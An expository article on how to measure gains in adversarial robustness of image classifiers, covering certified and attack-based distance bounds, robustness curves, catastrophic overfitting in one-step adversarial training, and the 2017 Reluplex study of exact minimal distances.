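# Measuring gains in adversarial robustness: certified distances and empirical robustness curves

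## What it means for a classifier to become more robust

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change can mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, have the same problem.

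Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier to keep giving the right answer when its input is changed to make it fail. Researchers have proposed many methods for increasing it, but a good number have failed. According to Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, attackers had already broken more than half of the defenses in one year's accepted papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Several defenses that at first looked effective failed against a new kind of attack. A claim that a classifier has become more robust therefore needs a definition of robustness that does not depend on which attacks exist.

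### Norms and adversarial training

A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. Its size, ε, depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, and ℓ0 is the number of changed pixels. If two pixels each change by 0.1, the perturbation has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.2 in ℓ1, about 0.14 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ0. For CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour photographs, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 as the most common choice, which is eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A small norm is only a rough proxy for a change that a person would not notice. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) observes that what people notice depends on the image as well as the change,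 so no norm can reproduce it.

Adversarial training, one of the most popular defenses, trains the classifier on perturbed inputs that an attack generates against the current network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as one optimization problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an input with correct label y, S the set of allowed perturbations (say, all those up to a given ℓ∞ size), and L the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximization searches for the most damaging perturbation of each input, as an attack does. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under those perturbations. If the maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network.

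In practice an attack only approximates the maximum loss and may miss the worst perturbation, so a better attack may still defeat a network with a low training loss. The objective is also an average over inputs, so it can improve while some inputs get worse. Both problems are reasons to measure robustness separately from the training objective, input by input.

### The minimal adversarial distance

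The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on it. If the classifier is already wrong, the distance is zero by convention, as in *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020).

For a linear classifier, we can compute the distance from an input to the decision boundary by hand. Take a two-pixel image, x = (0.6, 0.4), and a classifier with weights w = (3, −1) and offset b = −1 that outputs "positive" when the score w·x + b is above zero. The score here is 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, and we suppose that "positive" is correct. A successful perturbation must lower the score by at least 0.4. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can move independently by up to ε, so the most damaging perturbation lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the second by ε. The score then drops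 by 3ε + ε = 4ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.4/4 = 0.1. The perturbed image, (0.5, 0.5), lies on the decision boundary, and any further push in that direction makes the output wrong.

In general, the ℓ∞ distance from the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the |wᵢ|. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) use Hölder's inequality to prove a formula for every ℓp norm. The numerator stays the same, and the denominator becomes the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example, the distance is 0.4/√10 ≈ 0.126 for ℓ2 and 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 for ℓ1.

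Whether training made a classifier more robust can depend on the choice of norm. Suppose that training replaces the classifier above with one that uses only the first pixel and labels the input positive when that pixel exceeds 0.48. The smallest change that flips the label now moves a single pixel by 0.12, so the distance is 0.12 in all three norms. The distance has increased in ℓ∞ (from 0.100 to 0.120), but it has decreased slightly in ℓ2 and more in ℓ1 (from 0.133 to 0.120).

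### Why attacks and proofs bound the distance from opposite sides

No such formula exists for a deep network, so one has to work with bounds. When an attack succeeds, the size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance, though not necessarily a close one. On the two-pixel image with the original weights, a simple attack that changes only the first pixel succeeds at 0.133, a third above the true minimum of 0.1. A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

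A proof gives a lower bound, called the certified distance, by showing that no perturbation below that size can succeed. This bound can be loose too. In the example, there are two pixels and neither weight exceeds 3 in absolute value, so the score can fall by at most 6ε. This certifies a distance of 0.4/6 ≈ 0.067. The true distance, 0.1, lies between this lower bound and the upper bound of 0.133. The same pair of bounds applies to classifiers other than neural networks. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) states it for decision trees, and Wang and colleagues use it for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

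Programs that produce such proofs are called verifiers. Given an input and a size ε, a verifier returns "true" (no successful perturbation exists), "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the input is robust whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" for every robust input. By this definition, even an attack is complete if failing to find a successful perturbation counts as "true", but it is not sound. Below, "complete verifier" means one that is also sound and that, given enough time, either proves robustness at size ε or returns a perturbation that breaks it. Running such a verifier at different sizes narrows the gap between the bounds as far as one likes.

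Complete verifiers can take a very long time because the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Incomplete verifiers, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes them, replace the network with a simpler relaxation and use less computation to find a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class wins. If the bound is positive, the certificate holds. Otherwise, the result doesn't show whether the network is fragile or the bound is just too loose.

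Szász and colleagues show that even a sound proof of a network's robustness need not hold for the deployed program. The proof applies to the network as a mathematical function with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers and may add them in varying order.

### The test for a single input

The paired change of an input is its minimal adversarial distance after training with a defense, minus its distance before. With a lower and an upper bound on each of the two distances, the change lies between

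(certified distance after − attack distance before) and (attack distance after − certified distance before).

The bounds prove a gain only if the certified distance after training exceeds the attack distance before it, which makes the left-hand value positive. They prove a loss only if the attack distance after training is below the certified distance before it, which makes the right-hand value negative. Otherwise, the bounds don't determine whether robustness increased or decreased.

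The two-pixel image gives an example of each outcome. Before training, the crude proof certifies 0.067 and the crude attack succeeds at 0.133. After training, let the classifier look only at the first pixel and answer "positive" above some threshold. The same crude methods, applied to three possible thresholds, give these ℓ∞ values:

| Threshold after training | Certified distance after | Attack distance after | Paired change lies between | Verdict | True change |
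|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.017 and 0.233 | gain | +0.20 |
| 0.48 | 0.060 | 0.120 | −0.073 and 0.053 | undecided | +0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.050 | −0.108 and −0.017 | loss | −0.05 |

In the middle row, the attack distance fell from 0.133 to 0.120 and the certified distance fell from 0.067 to 0.060, but the true distance rose from 0.100 to 0.120. Comparing only the attack distances, or only the certified distances, would have given the wrong sign. Such comparisons are common because they take little compute, but they mix a change in the classifier with a change in how well the method works on it. Training may make a network harder to attack without moving its decision boundary away from the input, or easier to verify without making it more robust. The two-bound test avoids this error, but it leaves many inputs undecided when the bounds are loose. With exact distances,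 the test is always conclusive and gives a gain of 0.02 for the middle row.

### Targeted and untargeted distances

With more than two classes, an input can be misclassified in more than one way. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, such as making the network read a handwritten 7 as a 1. Each wrong label has its own targeted distance, and the untargeted distance is the smallest of them. "Minimal adversarial distance" without further qualification means the untargeted distance.

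A perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label is also an untargeted success, so its size is an upper bound on the untargeted distance. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this in *Adversarial Frontiers*, where they guide the search with a target label but accept any misclassification it produces. However, a proof that no perturbation within a given distance produces one particular wrong label does not rule out the others, so an untargeted certificate has to exclude them all.

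Averages over target labels can mislead for the same reason. Suppose training changes an input's distances to its two wrong labels from 0.05 and 0.07 to 0.04 and 0.30. The mean targeted distance nearly triples, from 0.06 to 0.17, but an attacker who accepts any wrong label now needs a perturbation of 0.04 instead of 0.05.

### Robustness curves and the mean distance

A test set has many inputs, and a robustness curve puts their distances into one picture. For n inputs with minimal adversarial distances d₁, …, dₙ, the curve is

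ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / n.

At ε = 0 the robustness curve equals ordinary accuracy, since misclassified inputs have distance zero, and it never rises as ε grows. Göpfert and colleagues introduced the term but plotted the complement, robust error, which rises instead. For five inputs with distances 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13, the accuracy curve starts at 0.8, drops to 0.6 at ε = 0.02 and to 0.2 at 0.05, and reaches zero at 0.13.

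The area under the curve equals the mean distance. To see why, consider one input. It counts as robust for every ε from zero up to dᵢ and not beyond, so alone it contributes a rectangle of height 1 and width dᵢ. Averaging the rectangles gives the curve, and averaging their areas gives the mean:

∫ ρ(ε) dε = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n, with the integral running from zero to infinity.

In the example, the area is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.05, which equals the mean of the five distances. The input at distance 0.13 alone accounts for more than half of the area.

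The identity holds only if misclassified inputs count as zeros in the average. Leaving them out can make a classifier look more robust when it has become worse. Over the four correctly classified inputs, the mean distance is 0.0625. If training made the classifier wrong on the input with distance 0.02 and changed nothing else, the mean over correct inputs would rise to about 0.077, while the area would fall to 0.046. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses an older definition of robustness, the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the estimated label, whether or not that label is correct. Under this definition, a misclassified input far from the decision boundary raises the score.

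For real networks the true curve is usually out of reach, and two others enclose it. Replacing each dᵢ with the certified distance gives certified accuracy, which lies on or below the true curve. Attack distances give a curve on or above it, because, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* notes, stronger attacks may exist that nobody has discovered yet. (Papers that plot robust error have the two the other way up: Risse and colleagues use attacks to bound the error from below.)

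The two-bound test then applies at each perturbation size ε. It proves a gain in robust accuracy only if certified accuracy after training exceeds accuracy under attack before training, and a loss only if accuracy under attack after training is below certified accuracy before training. Proving a gain over a range of sizes requires the certified curve after training to lie above the attack curve from before training throughout that range. Proving a gain in mean distance requires only comparing the areas under these two curves, but this is a weaker claim because a large gain at some sizes can outweigh a loss at others.

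If both curves come from the same test inputs, a proven gain at one perturbation size ε implies that some individual inputs became more robust. Suppose 40% of inputs have certified distances above ε after training, while only 25% had attack distances above ε before. Then at least 15% of the inputs are in the first group but not the second, and each of these passes the single-input test for a gain.

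The distances of the remaining inputs may have risen or fallen. For example, if training raises one input's distance from 0.02 to 0.12 and lowers another's from 0.10 to 0.04, the curve is nowhere lower than before and the mean rises from 0.06 to 0.08, even though the second input lost more than half its distance.

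## Adversarial training with a one-step attack

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run again on every batch of training images. The version that takes the least computation uses a single-step attack. A network trained this way can appear much more robust when tested with that attack, yet have no robustness to other perturbations of the same size.

The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss:

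δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear classifier, such as the two-pixel example above, FGSM finds the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation. For a deep network, it is guaranteed to do so only if the gradient stays constant over all perturbations up to size ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)))

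Clipping moves any pixel change outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearest limit. The attacker can also restart from several random points and keep the best result. Training with a K-step PGD attack takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared FGSM and PGD training on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, using the same speed-ups for both. Training took 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD.

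### Catastrophic overfitting

The FGSM-trained network in that comparison correctly classified 85.18% of unperturbed test images but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack of size 8/255. The PGD-trained network correctly classified 50.69% under the same attack. Wong and colleagues found that the FGSM network had been fairly robust earlier in training but lost its robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). They named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

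*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports accuracy under both attacks throughout the collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so someone monitoring only FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained for 200 epochs and averaged results over three runs. Their one-step method started from a random perturbation, as Wong and colleagues had recommended. The table gives test accuracy in percent. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

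| Attack used in training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 39.4 |

Under FGSM, the collapsed network looks nearly twice as robust as the PGD-trained one. Its accuracy under FGSM is higher than its accuracy without an attack. True robust accuracy can't be higher, because an attacker may always leave the image unchanged. The excess comes from images that the network misclassified until FGSM changed them. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the correctly classified images, accuracy under FGSM fell to 84.4%.

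The successful PGD attacks show that almost every image has a minimal adversarial distance of at most 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore almost zero, so one-step training cannot have increased it.

### Why a full-size step can fail where a shorter one succeeds

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that one-step training has two quite different optimal solutions, both with low training loss. Either no small perturbation causes a high loss, or damaging perturbations exist but FGSM doesn't find them. The paper also reports that even undefended networks easily classified FGSM examples made against adversarially trained networks, so training had made the attack itself weaker.

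A small example shows how this can happen. Let s be the fraction of the full FGSM step that we take, and suppose that the correct class wins by a margin of

m(s) = 1 − 6s + 6s².

The margin is 1 at both s = 0 and s = 1, so the network classifies the original image and the fully perturbed one correctly. At s = 0.5, the margin is −0.5 and the network is wrong. FGSM uses only the slope at the start, −6, which would put the margin at −5 after a full step if the function were linear. The full step instead lands beyond the interval where the network is wrong, which runs from about s = 0.21 to s = 0.79. PGD with steps of a quarter of ε succeeds on its first step, at s = 0.25, where the margin is −0.125. At ε = 8/255, this image has a minimal adversarial distance of at most 1.7/255.

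Kim and colleagues call this decision boundary distortion. They take the images that the network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and measure the share that it misclassifies after some shorter step in the same direction. In one run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and accuracy recovered. Then it returned, and the network never regained its robustness. Wong and colleagues had already found that PGD's changes to individual pixels tended to lie well inside the allowed range on collapsed networks, but near its limits on robust ones.

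The underlying change is a loss of local linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it with gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way. During the collapse, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. They also reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where a single filter became an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. This is good evidence that the filter was a cause in the small network, but they could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

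### Prevention and recent explanations

To prevent this failure, Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random perturbation. With a step of 10/255, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 46.06%, but with a step of 16/255 accuracy was 0.00% again. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start only raises the largest perturbation size at which training works, from 6/255 to 9/255. They attribute the benefit to shorter perturbations rather than to randomness. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start delayed the failure from epoch 20 to epoch 70, so a short training run can end before it appears.

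Other remedies change the loss surface or the step length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even over 200 epochs, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Kim and colleagues try several step lengths along the FGSM direction and train on the shortest one that causes an error. Their method took about four hours to train and gave 32.5% to 33.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with eleven hours and 40.5% for seven-step PGD training.

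Three papers offer further explanations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training images already have a lower loss after the attack than before it. Penalizing this behaviour prevented the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, where a pattern in the input triggers a particular output. This comparison would fit the excess accuracy in the table above, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and may leave a trace of that label in the image.

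Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training doesn't repair the damage. He saved the network's weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of them. Within one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy without an attack rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back.

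During the collapse, images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first. The order was moderately similar in a second training run (rank correlation 0.48).

To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed, and none of the runs with it did. However, the reset only works together with extra loss terms; with plain FGSM training, the running average drifts too.

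These explanations are compatible, and a remedy that works doesn't prove that its author has found the root cause. Each remedy must still be tested with an attack stronger than FGSM to confirm that it worked.

### Testing with the attack used in training

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues described the general problem in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), four years before catastrophic overfitting was named. Researchers would find adversarial examples with one algorithm, train on them, and then use the same algorithm to show that the new network had fewer adversarial examples. But the network might only have overfitted to that algorithm.

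They proposed two measures that depend on the distance d from an input to the nearest change of label, whichever algorithm estimates it. (They count any change in the network's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct.) Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a distance of at most ε, and adversarial severity is the mean distance among those inputs:

φ(ε) = P(d ≤ ε)  and  μ(ε) = E[d | d ≤ ε].

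For four inputs with distances 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13 and a threshold of 0.06, the frequency is 3/4 and the severity is 0.04. A smaller severity is worse because the adversarial examples lie closer to the inputs, but severity can also fall when robustness improves. If training raises both distances of 0.05 to 0.07, the frequency drops to 1/4 and the severity to 0.02, although no input has become less robust.

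To estimate the distances, Bastani and colleagues searched only the region around each input where the network is exactly linear. Within that region, finding the smallest perturbation towards a given label is a linear program, which a standard solver can handle. The result is an upper bound on the true distance, since a closer adversarial example may lie outside the region. They compared this method with L-BFGS, the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, on a network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The threshold was 20 brightness steps out of 255.

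| Network | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples reduced the adversarial frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by only 2.5% when measured with the stronger linear-program method. Fine-tuning on linear-program examples reduced the frequency on both measures, so overfitting to one algorithm is a less likely explanation for that reduction. However, that network's severity value fell from 12.4 to 11.7, possibly for the reason given in the four-input example. Bastani and colleagues also ran FGSM on the original network and found one adversarial example among 10,000 test images, compared with about 715 using the linear program.

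### Gradient masking and sanity checks

In gradient masking, successful perturbations exist but the network's gradients do not lead to them, so attacks that follow the gradients fail and the network looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists signs of gradient masking that an evaluator can check for without knowing the true distances.

Accuracy must fall to zero when ε is large enough, because an attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace the image with one from another class. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 can already turn any image solid gray, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that no classifier can beat random guessing at that size. If accuracy under an attack is still above random guessing there, the attack has failed to find perturbations that must exist.

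Accuracy must also never rise as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller size is still allowed at a larger one. Under FGSM alone, however, the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' collapsed network rises from 84.5% at size zero to 95.1% at 8/255. Running FGSM at several sizes between these would also reveal a distorted boundary, since shorter steps succeed on images where the full step fails.

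Finally, iterative attacks should do at least as well as one-step attacks. If they do worse, they may be stuck at a local maximum of the loss or contain a bug. The collapsed networks pass this check because PGD beats FGSM on them by a wide margin, but running PGD for the check exposes the false gain. The number of steps also matters, since in Pan's experiment accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack but collapsed under a ten-step attack.

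*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a defense that passes. Its accuracy was 76.31% under a one-step attack and 43.65% under a 20-step attack. As ε grew from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy under the 20-step attack fell from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%.

Such results rule out some faulty attacks, but they don't show that the attack found the smallest perturbations. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network. The defense showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking, yet an attack that averaged gradients over many draws of the noise broke it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four more defenses that passed the tests although their reported robustness was too high. For these defenses,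 one term of the attack's loss dominated the others, so the attack searched in a poor direction.

The checks compare attack results with one another and with what is possible at extreme sizes. Neither these checks nor a combination of many attacks gives a lower bound on the distance at the sizes of interest. To get one, Wong and colleagues used exact verification on small MNIST networks. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, they verified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network (this time with a random start) and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, although verification was too slow at 0.3, the size used in training. They did not verify an undefended network, so these figures prove a level of robustness but not a gain. Carlini, Katz and colleagues had already compared a small network before and after iterative adversarial training in 2017, and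 proved that the training increased distances.

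## The 2017 study of provably minimal distances

Attack distances alone can't prove that training made a network more robust. In *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (2017), later retitled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues computed the minimal distances. They started from the result of a strong attack and used a complete verifier to search for closer adversarial examples. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this the first serious calculation of exact robustness.

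The network classifies MNIST digits, which have 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. It has three layers of 24 hidden units each and about 20,000 weights, and its accuracy is 97%. It is small because verifiers at the time could handle only a few hundred units. Carlini and colleagues trained a second version with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues.

The 2017 study paired each of ten arbitrarily chosen test images with its nine wrong labels, which gave 90 image–target pairs. For each pair, it searched for the smallest perturbation, in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, that makes each of the two networks output that wrong label.

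### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its goal is the smallest perturbation δ for which the network outputs a target label t. Gradient methods can't easily handle the condition "the output is t", so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty:

minimize ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

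Zᵢ is the score for label i before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The penalty g is the highest other score minus the target's score, or zero if the target's score is at least as high. If the target has a score of 2 and the best other label has a score of 5, the penalty is 3.

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty. If c is too small, the search stays close to the original image and never reaches the target label. If c is too large, the search follows the direction that reduces the penalty fastest and ends with an unnecessarily large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that still lets the search reach the target label. They compared seven penalty functions and found that the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best.

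The attack needs a further adjustment for the ℓ∞ norm. This norm depends only on the largest pixel change, so gradient descent shrinks one pixel's change while another grows, and then the two swap places. Carlini and Wagner penalize every pixel change that exceeds a limit τ. The limit starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the search keeps all changes below it, until the search fails. The 10% steps alone can leave the result up to 11% above the smallest limit at which the search would have succeeded.

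Local minima can cause a larger error. Gradient descent stops at a perturbation that no small adjustment improves, even if a much smaller perturbation exists in another direction.

### Reluplex and the binary search

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built the verifier, Reluplex, for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it leaves a positive input unchanged (the unit is active) and turns a negative one into zero (the unit is inactive). If we knew which units were active, the network would be a linear function, and checking whether a perturbation of size at most ε produces label t would be a linear program. But 72 hidden units have 2⁷² possible combinations of states, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many to try one by one.

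Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, and gives each unit's input and output separate variables. These variables may temporarily violate the rule "output = max(0, input)", and Reluplex repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only if that unit needs repeated repairs. The implementation by Katz and colleagues does this after five repairs. Reluplex also tracks the range of each unit's possible inputs. If the whole range is positive, the unit must be active and needs no case split.

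Katz and colleagues give a small example that needs no splits. A network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The task is to determine whether the output can be at least 0.5.

1. Reluplex starts with all variables at 0. The output is too low, so it sets the output to 0.5.
2. The two units' outputs must add up to 0.5, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5. The input of that unit is still 0, which violates the ReLU rule.
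3. It raises the first unit's input to 0.5, which requires x = 0.5.
4. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as the rule demands. Every condition now holds, so the answer is yes, with x = 0.5 as the example.

When no solution exists, Reluplex has to rule out every case it opened. Katz and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete, but their program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, which they acknowledge does not guarantee soundness. Anyone can check a "yes" by running the network on the perturbed image that Reluplex returns, but a "no" is harder to check. The 2017 study relies on this program for both answers.

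Reluplex checks whether a successful perturbation exists within a given size, so Carlini and colleagues used binary search to find the minimal distance. They kept a lower limit, within which Reluplex had proved that no successful perturbation exists, and an upper limit, within which they knew of one. The lower limit started at zero and the upper limit at the attack distance. Each call to Reluplex tested the midpoint and halved the interval, and the search stopped when the interval was no wider than 0.001.

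Suppose that the attack succeeds at 0.042 and the true targeted distance is 0.0385. The search then takes six calls:

| Call | Size tested | Does a perturbation exist? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | no | 0.0210 to 0.0420 |
| 2 | 0.0315 | no | 0.0315 to 0.0420 |
| 3 | 0.0368 | no | 0.0368 to 0.0420 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | yes | 0.0368 to 0.0394 |
| 5 | 0.0381 | no | 0.0381 to 0.0394 |
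| 6 | 0.0387 | yes | 0.0381 to 0.0387 |

The lower end of the final interval is a certified distance for this target label, and the upper end is an attack distance. The study reports the upper end, which exceeds the true distance by at most 0.001. For simplicity, the discussion below treats the reported distances as exact.

A search that starts at 0.18 needs eight calls to Reluplex. An ℓ1 search that starts at about 7.6, the average on the original network, needs thirteen. The ℓ1 queries are also harder. Reluplex has no absolute value function, so Carlini and colleagues wrote |x| as ReLU(2x) − x, which adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. For the many searches that ran out of time, the study uses the smallest successful perturbation size found before the timeout.

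### The distances before and after training

The table below gives the averages for both networks. A "solved" pair is one whose search finished. The last column is the average improvement over the attack.

| Network and norm | Pairs | Attack distance | Distance after search | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ℓ∞ | 38 solved | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Original, ℓ∞ | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
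| Original, ℓ1 | 6 solved | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Original, ℓ1 | all 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 solved | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 solved | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | all 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 4.5% |

The improvement is smaller over all 90 pairs than over the solved ones. When a search times out early, the recorded distance is still at or near the attack distance, so the attack looks almost optimal. The smaller improvement therefore doesn't show that the attack did better on the unsolved pairs.

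To measure the effect of training, Carlini and colleagues used the 35 pairs that they had solved in ℓ∞ for both networks:

| Network | Attack distance | Exact distance | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.18 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

The mean exact distance rose from 0.039 before training to 0.165 after it, an increase of 323%. Carlini and colleagues write that training improved the distance by 423%, but 423% is the ratio of the new distance to the old (0.165/0.039 ≈ 4.23).

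The distance did not rise for every pair. In seven of the 35, it was smaller after training, by 12.8% on average. For a pair that started at the mean of 0.039, a fall of this size is 0.005, five times the precision of the search. If all seven started near the mean, they ended at about 0.034, and the other 28 must have averaged about 0.2 after training. The typical gain among pairs that improved was then larger than the mean suggests, and a fifth of the pairs had no gain at all. (With only 35 pairs, the share of losses is itself uncertain.)

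### Why the attack measured nearly the same gain

On the same 35 pairs, the attack distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated the distances on both networks, but it gave almost the right factor. To see why, let d₁ and d₂ be the exact distances before and after training, and let e₁ and e₂ be the attack's relative errors. The attack distances are (1 + e₁)d₁ and (1 + e₂)d₂, so their ratio is

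(d₂ / d₁) · (1 + e₂) / (1 + e₁).

If the two errors are equal, the second fraction is 1 and the ratio is exact, however large the errors are. Here the attack's mean is 7.7% too high before training and 9.1% too high after, so the measured factor is too large by a factor of 1.091/1.077, or about 1.3%. The figures of 11% to 12% in the table average the improvement pair by pair, so pairs with tiny distances count as much as the others.

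Equal percentage errors cancel in a ratio but not in a difference. The absolute gain is 0.138 when measured with the attack and 0.126 when measured with the exact distances, so the attack overestimates it by almost 10%.

The errors also vary a lot from pair to pair. In many cases, Carlini and colleagues found a perturbation 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. Suppose a pair's exact distance falls from 0.050 to 0.044 after training, and the attack's distance is exact before training but 25% too high afterward. The attack's distance then rises from 0.050 to 0.055, a gain of 10%, although the exact distance fell by 12%. An attack with the same average error on both networks can therefore measure the average gain well and still miscount the pairs whose distance fell.

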